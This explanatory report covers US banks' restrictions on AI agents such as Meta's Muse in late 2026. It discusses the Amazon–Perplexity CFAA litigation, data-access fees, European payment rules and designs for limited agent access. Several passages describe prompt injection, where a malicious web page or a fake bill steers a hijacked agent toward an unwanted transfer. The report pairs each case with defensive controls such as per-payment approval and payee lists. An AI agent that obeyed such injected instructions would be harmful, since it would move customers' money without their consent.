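Banks and financial technology companies had fought over outside access before Muse existed. In July 2025, with the future of the CFPB's rule in doubt, JPMorgan told data aggregators that it would start charging them for customer data they had been getting free. JPMorgan complained about the volume of requests. In an internal memo that CNBC reported, the bank counted 1.89 billion requests from aggregators in June 2025 and said customers had initiated only 13% of them.

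Plaid reached a new agreement with JPMorgan that September, at a price the companies did not publish. Plaid was in a weak position to insist on free access because JPMorgan controlled the connection, and Plaid's clients could hardly offer a budgeting app that didn't work at the largest US bank.

The fees and the Plaid deal then became points of contention in the debate over the CFPB's rewrite, according to Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan Data Fees Take Center Stage in Open Banking Battle* (2025). One commenter argued that charging lets the market set the value of the service and pays for its upkeep. The objection is that customers can't shop around for access to their own records, since only JPMorgan holds a JPMorgan customer's data. A fee could also be high enough to put a small app out of business.

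Fidelity and Schwab had used a different kind of leverage when they stopped outside apps from logging in with customers' passwords. An app that wanted to keep its users had to accept the connection the broker offered, on the broker's terms. Fidelity had created the Akoya network to run these connections, and later shared ownership with a group of large banks.

These disputes suggest that, without an enforceable rule, the institution holding the account largely sets the terms of access. It can block password-based access for security reasons and then charge for the alternative. Banks could easily do the same to agents. An agent that checks a balance every hour sends far more requests than a person who opens an app twice a week, so fees based on volume would make it expensive to run.

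The new rule may strengthen the banks' position. In August the CFPB was moving towards lifting the ban on fees, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Spotlights Data-Access Fees* (2026). Berry's *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (2026) reported that experts expected another lawsuit, from either banks or financial technology companies depending on how the agency treated fees.

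Besides the fees, banks may care about keeping direct contact with their customers. Open Banker's *Who Does the Agent Work For?* recounts how banks lost everyday payments, and the information that came with them, to companies such as PayPal. It reports that 77% of consumers manage their accounts mainly through banks' own digital channels. If customers began talking to Muse instead, banks could lose much of that contact even if they kept every deposit.

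### Amazon's case against Perplexity

A bank can block an agent at its login page without a court's permission, but it may need a court's help if the block fails and the agent's maker won't stop. The closest precedent is Amazon's November 2025 lawsuit against Perplexity, whose Comet browser has an assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law.

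An older case, Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), seemed to favour Amazon. The Ninth Circuit held that a website may revoke an outside company's access even if users have willingly shared their passwords. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that a company violates the CFAA if it continues after receiving a written demand to stop. On 9 March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon accounts, finding that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission regardless of what the customer had agreed to.

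The Ninth Circuit threw out that order on 4 August. It was the first federal appeals court to consider how the CFAA applies to AI agents, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The decision depended on how Comet works. According to Rijo's *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026), Comet runs on the customer's own computer. When the customer asks for a product, the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Only the customer's computer contacts Amazon.

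The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges held that "whoever" means a person and that the assistant is a tool, so the customer was the one accessing Amazon. They distinguished Power Ventures because that company's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook without passing through a user's machine. They also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary customers to criminal liability for using an agent, according to McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*.

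Muse's browser, by contrast, runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, so Meta's computers contact the bank directly. The judges said that such facts might change the result, and Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) says that agents that don't go through the user's computer face greater legal risk. According to a news report republished by Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung had suggested a different view of the case at the June hearing, in which the user gives Perplexity the key and Perplexity enters Amazon's computers. That fairly describes what happens when a customer gives Muse a bank password.

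Meta could reply that each virtual machine is in effect the customer's own computer, hosted by Meta. Eric Goldman, a law professor who published McCarthy's analysis with his own comments, compared the Perplexity ruling to an earlier copyright case about Cablevision. Cablevision kept customers' television recordings on its own equipment, but the court held that the customers had made them by pressing the button. The comparison helps Meta, though a recorder that responds to one button is much simpler than an agent that chooses its own steps. A bank that had told Meta in writing to stay out would probably have a better case than Amazon had against Perplexity.

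A bank might also find it easier than Amazon did to show harm. Amazon complained that the assistant might not pick the best price or product. The judges thought this complaint weak and abstract, and Amazon's cybersecurity concerns did not convince them either. A bank could point to the risk of a customer losing their savings, although a documented loss would strengthen its case.

On 10 September the Ninth Circuit rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Perplexity, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relied more on contract law. Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If Amazon can show that those servers contacted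 its store directly, the reasoning in the August decision would no longer fit the facts. That decision concerned only a temporary order, and the case does not appear to have reached a final judgment.

### What terms of service can do

The Ninth Circuit said in a footnote that its ruling did not stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service. Amazon soon relied on those terms against Meta's agent, Muse. Meta had declined a request to remove Amazon from Muse, Constantin reported, and Amazon began blocking the agent on the evening of 20 September. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent violated conditions they had agreed to.

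Contracts give banks a similar basis for refusing agents, but they mainly bind the customer. A bank can suspend the online access of someone who shares a password, and that threat may deter many people. A bank would be reluctant to sue its own customers, and a Muse user's agreement to a checking account's terms does not bind Meta. A bank could still try to argue that Meta wrongfully induced customers to break those terms, because the Ninth Circuit left such claims open.

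Goldman argues that website owners need some power to keep out hostile programs but tend to claim more than they need. Goldman also warns that if every site can ban agents in its terms, people could unknowingly break a contract by asking an assistant to run an errand.

The August ruling could even help banks in disputes over losses, because it treats the agent as a tool the customer uses. But the Ninth Circuit limited its decision to the meaning of "access" in the anti-hacking laws, so a court applying Regulation E would not have to follow it.

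### Could the bans break competition law?

US competition law generally lets a company choose whom it does business with. The main exception is a monopolist that refuses to deal to protect its monopoly, and no bank has a monopoly on checking accounts. A customer who wants to use an agent can move to a bank that allows it, though changing banks takes some effort.

The law is much stricter if competitors agree to shut someone out. Five of the largest US banks and brokers announced or began restrictions within ten days in October. The timing looks coordinated, but it does not prove an agreement. They were all reacting to the same new product, and the other firms could read Dimon's remarks in the news. A challenger would need evidence that the firms decided together.

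The risk could grow as banks write the terms for letting agents back in. If several banks used a jointly owned company to set one price for agents, or to admit their own agents and exclude Meta's, regulators would have more reason to investigate. Banks can agree on security standards much more safely than on prices.

### How officials and critics responded

Regulators reportedly welcomed the October restrictions in private, which would be unsurprising because bank supervisors usually prefer caution. But none of the main federal banking agencies appears to have endorsed the bans publicly, and private approval does not settle whether a ban is lawful. In public, officials worried more about the side effects, such as faster bank runs and terms that make customers responsible for agents' mistakes. The CFPB can act against unfair or deceptive practices without finishing its data rule.

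Members of Congress had begun asking about agents before the bans. In June Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, worried that the law might not be clear enough when an agent's payment "goes off the rails", according to the Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026). Maxine Waters, the senior Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee, asked for comments on how existing law applies to AI in finance. The National Consumer Law Center (2026) replied in August on behalf of its low-income clients.

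A proposed AI AGENT Act would deal with refusals more directly. According to OvationCXM, a software company, the Federal Trade Commission would keep a public registry of certified agents, and a website could legally block any agent not on it. This would give banks clear authority to refuse unregistered agents, but it might make it harder for them to refuse a registered one. It is unclear how far the bill has advanced.

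Financial technology and consumer groups seem to have said little about the October bans, but their earlier positions suggest what they might object to. The Financial Technology Association defended a rule that would have made banks share data free of charge. In the Perplexity case, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, joined Mozilla and others in a brief explaining that Perplexity, the assistant's maker, never contacted Amazon's servers. The judges relied on that account. Judge Milan Smith wrote that barring Perplexity "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

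That argument is weaker for banks, because a customer usually loses less from a bad purchase than from an emptied account. It is more persuasive against a ban that also stops agents from reading data. No large US bank has clearly imposed such a ban.

### The right to start a payment in Europe

The EU's second Payment Services Directive, which has applied since 2018, lets outside firms start payments from a customer's account as well as read its data. To start a payment, a firm must be licensed and have the customer's explicit agreement. The UK kept equivalent rules after leaving the EU. A bank can't insist on a contract with the firm first. It may refuse access only for objective, documented reasons connected with unauthorised or fraudulent access, and it must report the refusal to its regulator.

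These rules also address several problems that US banks raised in October. The firm has to identify itself to the bank, so the bank doesn't have to guess who is there from pointer movements. The customer normally confirms each payment through the bank's own security check, which for an online payment is tied to the amount and the recipient. The bank refunds the customer for any unauthorised payment and can then recover the money from the firm if the firm was at fault.

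Britain goes further for transfers between a customer's own accounts. Its competition authority required the nine largest banks to let licensed firms make these transfers without charge. The customer sets the limits once and doesn't have to approve every transfer. A British customer could use such a service to move spare cash from a current account to their own savings account at another bank. Citi and JPMorgan forbid outside agents to make this kind of transfer.

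Muse would get these rights only if Meta had a licence that covers payments or used a licensed partner to start payments. An unlicensed agent that logs in with a customer's password has no right of access, so a bank in Frankfurt or London could block it at the login page, much as Schwab does. But if Muse prepared a transfer and a licensed firm submitted it with the customer's consent, the bank would probably need evidence of a specific problem to refuse it.

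## What forms of controlled access are being built?

Banks and technology companies have made the most progress on letting outside agents read accounts and make card purchases. Many people would find an agent more useful if it could also pay bills from their checking account, with the bank asking them to approve each payment. No large US bank appears to have offered this by early December 2026.

The most cautious form of access is read-only data through an aggregator. The riskiest lets an agent do nearly everything the customer can.

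### Reading data through an aggregator

When a customer connects an agent through Plaid, the bank can identify the customer and Plaid, but it may know less about the agent because the requests come from Plaid. To treat Muse differently from a budgeting app, the bank would need Plaid to tell it which one each request is for.

The customer approves the connection once. The bank can log every data request but can't see what the agent does with the data afterwards. Many banks list connected apps on their websites, so customers can cancel a token there without relying on the agent's maker.

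Many people already use this kind of connection. When JPMorganChase extended its agreement with Plaid, Plaid's chief operating officer, Eric Sager, said that millions of Chase customers relied on Plaid every day. Most were presumably using ordinary apps, since the extension was agreed about a year before Muse launched.

### A bank's own MCP server

An MCP server is a program that a bank can run to answer requests from AI models. It provides a set of tools, each with a name, a description and a list of the inputs it requires. One tool might return a balance, and another might list the transactions between two dates.

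To connect an AI app, the customer logs in on the bank's own page, and the app receives an access token. The app then fetches the list of tools the bank offers. If the customer asks how much they spent on groceries in November, the model chooses the transactions tool and fills in the dates. The bank's server checks that the token covers that tool and sends back the data. If the bank hasn't built a tool for transfers, the model can't transfer money through this connection, even if a malicious web page tells it to.

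The bank deals directly with the AI app, so it can log which app used which tool, for which customer and when. It can cancel one customer's token or block an app for all customers, but it still can't see the conversation that led to a request.

EconoTimes pointed out that an app's access through MCP depends on what the connected system makes available. Using MCP therefore does not make a connection safe. A bank could add a money-transfer tool to its server, and would then have to decide when the customer must approve a transfer.

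### Schwab's trial and its own assistant

Schwab, which held $13.33 trillion of clients' assets at the end of September, began its trial of an MCP server with traders and a single AI model, which is not allowed to move money. Wurster told financial advisers in Boston that an MCP server gave Schwab "control over that entire experience", Cohen reported.

Schwab does not seem to have named the model or published a list of what it is allowed to fetch. A trader would probably want it to see prices, balances and current investments. It is also unclear whether the trial lets the model place trades. The clients who already trade through language models may be using Schwab's existing API for traders instead of the new server.

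Claude for Financial Advisors provides a separate, read-only connection for financial advisers. An adviser could ask Claude which clients were holding a lot of cash, but would have to make any trades in Schwab's own systems. The companies plan to offer it to the more than 16,000 independent advisory firms that Schwab serves, according to the company news accompanying Schwab's *Rick Wurster interview on Bloomberg* (2026).

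For ordinary clients, Schwab has built its own assistant, Charley, introduced in late September. Schwab said it would release Charley in phases from October to eligible US clients, on its website and in its app. According to Schwab, Charley would combine the firm's information, tools and resources in one conversation. Clients can use it without giving another company a password or token. It is unclear whether Charley can carry out transactions or only help clients find things.

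Charley has made more visible progress than the MCP trial. Wurster (2026) told clients in *CEO's Note* on 13 November that the assistant had launched, and Schwab plans to extend it to advisers eventually. By early December, Schwab did not appear to have announced any of the extra clients and models planned for the trial, but it had outlined the trial only seven weeks earlier.

Charley is a poor substitute for an outside agent if the client wants to compare products from different companies. A client who asks where to put spare cash will probably hear about Schwab's products, even if another company pays more.

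### One bill payment, from request to settlement

The IMF has proposed separating an agent's payment into three layers: deciding what to pay, authorising the payment and settling it (transferring the money). An agent fits most naturally in the first layer. The bank can then use fixed rules for the other two, so a mistake by the agent doesn't automatically become a transfer.

Suppose the customer with $15,000 in checking wants Muse to pay a $180 electricity bill, at a bank that asks customers to approve each payment. It could work like this:

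1. The customer logs in on the bank's own page and gives Muse an access token. The token lets Muse propose payments but not send them. The bank records that it issued the token for Meta's agent.
2. Muse finds the bill in the customer's email. It sends the bank the token, the payee, the amount and the date.
3. The bank checks that the token is valid and that the request came from Meta, which would be easier if Meta signed all of Muse's requests. It also checks that the account has enough money, then saves the payment as pending.
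4. The bank's app asks the customer to approve $180 to the electricity company. It takes the company's name from the bank's own records, so a hijacked Muse can't disguise the recipient. The customer approves with a fingerprint, and the approval works only for that amount and recipient.
5. The bank sends the money through ACH, a network that US banks use for wages and bills. The electricity company usually receives it within a day or two.
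6. The bank tells Muse when the payment has settled, so the agent doesn't have to guess whether the bill is paid.

The bank would keep a record of the request, the screen it showed the customer and the customer's approval. If the customer complained about a payment to the wrong roofer, this record would show whose name they had approved, but not what they had asked Muse to do, because Meta holds the conversation.

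The customer could withdraw Muse's permission in the bank's app without changing their password. The bank could then cancel any pending payments, but the $180 that had already settled would not come back.

This scheme would stop Muse from sending money on its own, but it wouldn't prevent every fraud. If a scammer emailed a convincing electricity bill with a different account number, Muse might propose the payment and the customer might approve it. The bank could reduce this risk by warning the customer that the account number had changed since last month.

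Banks already have many of the controls needed to give outside agents limited access. In comments to the Financial Stability Board, JPMorganChase listed controls it was adopting for AI agents, including a defined identity, the least access needed for the job, a traceable record of actions and rules for escalating higher-risk ones. A bank that can apply these controls to its own agents is better prepared to apply them to other companies' agents, though it has less control over how those agents work.

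Bank of America's demand that a person approve outgoing money would suit this kind of controlled access. In October Beliūnas wrote that some of the banks blocking agents were helping to design an official way in for Meta. No bank seems to have confirmed this, so his claim is weak evidence that such access is close.

### Limits set in advance

Customers could instead give an agent permission to make certain payments without asking each time. For example, the customer might let Muse pay up to $250 per payment and $600 a month for 90 days, only to four companies they have paid before. Muse could then pay the $180 electricity bill without asking. If the bill rose to $310 in a cold month, the bank would ask the customer to approve the payment.

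The bank identifies the customer when they set the limits, and attaches those limits to Muse's token. It can log how much of the monthly limit Muse has used, and the customer can lower the limits or cancel the token at any time. The bank has to enforce the limits itself, because if Meta enforced them, the bank would again be relying on safeguards it can't inspect.

The monthly limit matters as much as the $250 limit on each payment. Without a monthly limit, an agent that kept repeating a payment could empty the $15,000 account in 60 payments. The list of companies may help even more, because a prompt injection couldn't make Muse pay a criminal who wasn't on it. The customer also has a better chance of recovering an extra payment from an electricity company than from a scammer.

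Limits are less useful when an agent misunderstands a request. Michael Lozanoff, who runs merchant services at J.P. Morgan Payments, gave Tearsheet the example of asking an agent to reorder office supplies. If the usual item is out of stock, the agent might buy an expensive replacement that is still within its limit.

J.P. Morgan has also imagined how companies might use limits. In its fictional scenario, described by Treasury Today, a treasurer takes nine seconds to approve an AI system's proposal for reducing a financial risk, because it falls within limits the company has already authorised. The chief financial officer refuses to rush a proposal to borrow money, because the model's assumptions look out of date. Households could use the same approach, deciding quickly on routine payments and taking more care over unusual ones.

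### Full delegation

With full delegation, the agent could pay anyone, open accounts and move savings without further approval. This could still be safer than sharing a password if the agent used its own token, because the bank would know which actions were the agent's and could cancel its access without locking the customer out.

A sensible bank would still keep some powers from the agent. If an agent could change the phone number on the account or raise its own limits, it could remove the checks on everything else it did.

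The table compares these options for the customer with $15,000, using the limits from the earlier example. It includes only losses the agent could cause directly, so it leaves out losses from bad advice and stolen information.

| Form of access | When the customer approves | Most the agent could lose | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only through an aggregator | Once, when connecting | Nothing | Available at several large US banks |
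| Bank's MCP server without transfers | Once, when connecting | Nothing, unless it can trade | Schwab is running a trial |
| Each payment approved in the bank's app | Every time | Whatever the customer approves by mistake | No large US bank found offering it |
| Payments within limits | Once, and again for anything outside the limits | $600 a month | British banks support this for transfers between a customer's own accounts |
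| Full delegation | Once | $15,000, or the bank's transfer limit | No large bank found offering it |

Robinhood's arrangement falls between the last two rows because its customers can let agents trade shares and shop by card without approving each transaction. But this doesn't show that a bank could safely let agents make transfers the same way.

### How agents pay by card

Jack Forestell of Visa told Fortune that early shopping agents were good at finding products but often got stuck at the checkout and told users to buy the item themselves. The card networks' main solution is a stand-in card number that only one agent can use. Muse's one-time cards work similarly, but a network's stand-in number is linked to the customer's own card.

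The customer first links a card to the agent, and the bank that issued the card checks that the customer agreed. The card network then creates a stand-in number for the card. When the agent buys something, the shop receives this number and requests payment as usual. The network matches the number to the real card, and the bank approves or refuses the charge. If something goes wrong, the bank can cancel the stand-in number without replacing the card.

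Several companies launched competing schemes in 2025.

| Scheme | Launched | How it controls payments | Early participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa Intelligent Commerce | April 2025 | Stand-in card numbers for agents | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | April 2025 | Stand-in card numbers for registered agents | Microsoft, IBM, Citi, U.S. Bank |
| Google's Agent Payments Protocol | September 2025 | Signed records of what the customer asked for and approved | More than 60 companies, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal |
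| Stripe and OpenAI's Agentic Commerce Protocol | September 2025 | A payment key that works for one seller, up to a set amount | Etsy, Shopify |

A stand-in number can show which agent paid, but not whether it bought the right thing. Google's protocol addresses this with signed records called mandates. One mandate can hold the customer's instruction, such as "a silver phone for under $700", and another the exact items and price the customer approved. If a blue phone arrives, the records should show whether the agent, the shop or the customer made the mistake.

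A scheme with many participants may still have few users. In late 2025, OpenAI announced Instant Checkout, which let ChatGPT users buy products in a chat, but retired it in March 2026. *Visa thinks it's a great idea for AI agents to shop* (Ortutay and Sweet, 2026) reports that the feature made errors and that few merchants adopted it because of OpenAI's fee. Better payment technology would not have solved either problem.

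OpenAI tried again in June, announcing with Visa that people would be able to link Visa cards to ChatGPT. Visa compared the likely experience to Apple Pay, though neither company knew exactly what it would look like, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026). OpenAI's coding agents might eventually use the same system to buy computing power within limits the user sets, without asking each time.

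### Does JPMorgan want agents to use Chase cards?

Reports of JPMorgan's talks about building its cards into AI agents all seem to come from one article in The Information, which PYMNTS relayed on 7 December. JPMorgan does not appear to have published a statement about the talks, so the plan is plausible but unconfirmed.

The proposed system would connect Chase cards directly to agents. JPMorgan had not yet connected Chase cards to Muse or to Instinct, another personal agent, according to Yicai's Chinese report *摩根大通洽谈AI企业* (2026). A Chase customer could link a card to a wallet such as Stripe's Link or give the agent the card number. But the bank was already refusing purchases that agents made with card numbers customers had given them, so only the wallet was likely to work.

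Other parts of JPMorgan are preparing for agents. Its payments business works with Mirakl, a company that makes shops' catalogues easier for agents to search. JPMorgan processes the payments and replaces each customer's card number with a one-time stand-in, according to Evident's *How to unchain your agent*. The bank told This Week in Fintech that it wanted agents to act only with the user's explicit consent and within the merchant's rules. Its blockchain business, Kinexys, has tested payments by agents with the South Korean card company Hyundai Card, according to PYMNTS's *Hyundai Card and JPMorgan Test AI Agents’ Payments Abilities* (2026).

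These projects don't contradict Dimon's ban, because JPMorgan or its partners control how each payment happens.

### Why is a card purchase easier to permit than a transfer?

A card purchase has more protections than a bank transfer. The money goes to a merchant that a payment company has checked, and the customer's bank can refuse the charge. If the goods don't arrive, the customer can dispute the charge, and the card network's rules may let the bank take the money back. A transfer can go to almost anyone with an account, and a scammer may withdraw the money before the customer notices.

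A debit card is also riskier than a credit card for a customer who needs their balance to pay rent, because purchases come directly out of their deposits.

Card networks already have rules for dividing losses between banks and merchants. According to American Banker's *Why JPMorgan Payments has been 'pretty quiet' on agentic commerce*, the bank generally bears the loss from a fraudulent online purchase if it confirmed the customer's identity through a system called 3D Secure, and the merchant bears the loss if it skipped that check. Agents complicate these rules. If a customer asks an agent for a silver phone and receives a blue one, the bank might hold the merchant responsible, but many instructions are much vaguer.

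Banks also have a commercial reason to prefer card payments to transfers. They usually earn a fee when a customer pays by card, but they can lose cheap funding when a customer transfers savings elsewhere. The safety argument is strong enough to justify treating card payments and transfers differently, so the difference in treatment alone is weak evidence of the banks' motives.

### Is a blanket ban safer?

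A bank can announce a blanket ban quickly, and customers can easily understand it. The bank doesn't need to build approval screens or negotiate with Meta, and it can wait for agents to get better at resisting prompt injection. Few customers seem to use agents in their accounts so far, so the wait makes little difference to most people.

But a ban keeps out only the agents that a bank can detect. Customers who have no approved way to use an agent may share their passwords anyway, though there seems to be no direct evidence of how many would. In Canada, many people gave budgeting apps their passwords when they had no better way to connect, and banks hesitated to cut them off. Schwab's small number of blocked attempts suggests less demand for agents, but the number may grow as more people try agents.

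An approved connection would be much safer for customers who would otherwise share a password, but it would attract people who would never have shared one. Suppose 1,000 of a bank's customers would share passwords under a ban, but 100,000 would use an approved connection. Total losses would rise unless the approved connection cut the average loss per customer by at least 99%. Strict limits might achieve this for large thefts, but probably not for small mistakes such as paying a bill twice. The bank would have to weigh those losses against the time agents saved customers and the late fees they prevented.

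Banks can also refuse shared passwords while offering a better form of access, as several US banks already do for agents that only read data. I expect this to work better than a ban alone, because an agent company has less reason to evade a block when it can get legitimate access.

A complete ban is hard to justify for read-only access, since banks can already provide it without letting agents move money. A ban on transfers is easier to defend while banks lack a reliable way to ask customers for approval, but that defence will weaken if banks don't try to build one.

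### Do people read what they approve?

Customers who are asked to approve every payment may stop paying attention, which would weaken the safeguard. In the earlier example, where an agent makes 20 payments a month and gets one in 1,000 wrong, the customer would see one wrong payment in just over four years, on average. Few people would still be reading the requests as carefully by then as they did at the start.

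IBM (2026) noted that regulators want human approval to be "meaningful, not ceremonial", but that people can't practically review everything a fast-moving agent does. It recommended that people design the limits agents work within instead of approving each result. IBM sells AI systems to businesses, so it benefits if those systems need fewer human supervisors, but the problem it described is real.

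A bank could combine limits with approval. If 18 of a customer's 20 monthly payments went to familiar companies for ordinary amounts, the customer would have to approve only the other two, which would also be more likely to contain a serious mistake. The bank could make the customer type the amount of a large payment, or wait a few hours before paying someone new.

Customers seem to want some involvement in larger purchases. In a PYMNTS survey, 52% of consumers wanted to choose how to pay when an agent prepared a $300 purchase. But choosing a card is different from checking the seller and the price, so the survey doesn't show that people would read an approval request carefully.

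Banks may not have a strong reason to reduce the number of approval requests, because each approval gives them evidence that the customer authorised the payment, even if the customer tapped the button without reading. Banks would have more reason to design requests that people read if they had to share the cost of mistakes that customers approved.

### Who gets onto an approved list?

Approved lists would probably favour large companies at first. Schwab began its trial with one AI model, and JPMorgan is reportedly talking to leading technology firms. A bank has to review each agent's security and negotiate who pays for mistakes, so starting with a popular agent lets it reach more customers for the same work.

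A company's size can also be a fair reason to prefer its agent. If a flaw in an agent caused 1,000 customers to lose $4,000 each, a company that had agreed to repay them would owe $4 million. Meta could afford that, but a small start-up might not be able to. An open-source agent such as OpenClaw may have no company behind it to sign such an agreement.

Small customers can have trouble too. Schwab wants advisory firms to use Claude's enterprise plan because of its security controls, but the plan requires at least 20 paid users and most of Schwab's firms are too small to need that many, according to Cohen (2026), in *Schwab offers $4,800 credit to cover Claude enterprise seat cost for RIAs*. Schwab's credit is worth $240 per required seat, but a firm with five employees still has to buy 15 seats it doesn't need.

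Banks could make access fairer by publishing the security tests that an agent must pass and admitting any agent that passes them. Small companies could buy insurance to cover customers' losses, or connect through an aggregator that already has agreements with the banks. MCP may also help, since a company that builds its agent to use the standard doesn't have to write a completely new connection for each bank. But a bank that uses an open standard can still refuse any agent.

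The banks' own agents will have an advantage under any of these arrangements. Schwab's agent, Charley, is already inside the company's app and needs no separate permission. A bank could reduce this advantage by letting approved outside agents use the same tools as its own assistant, with the same limits and approval screens. If its assistant could move a customer's $9,000 into savings but an equally secure outside agent could not, the bank would need to justify the difference by something other than the danger of letting software move money.
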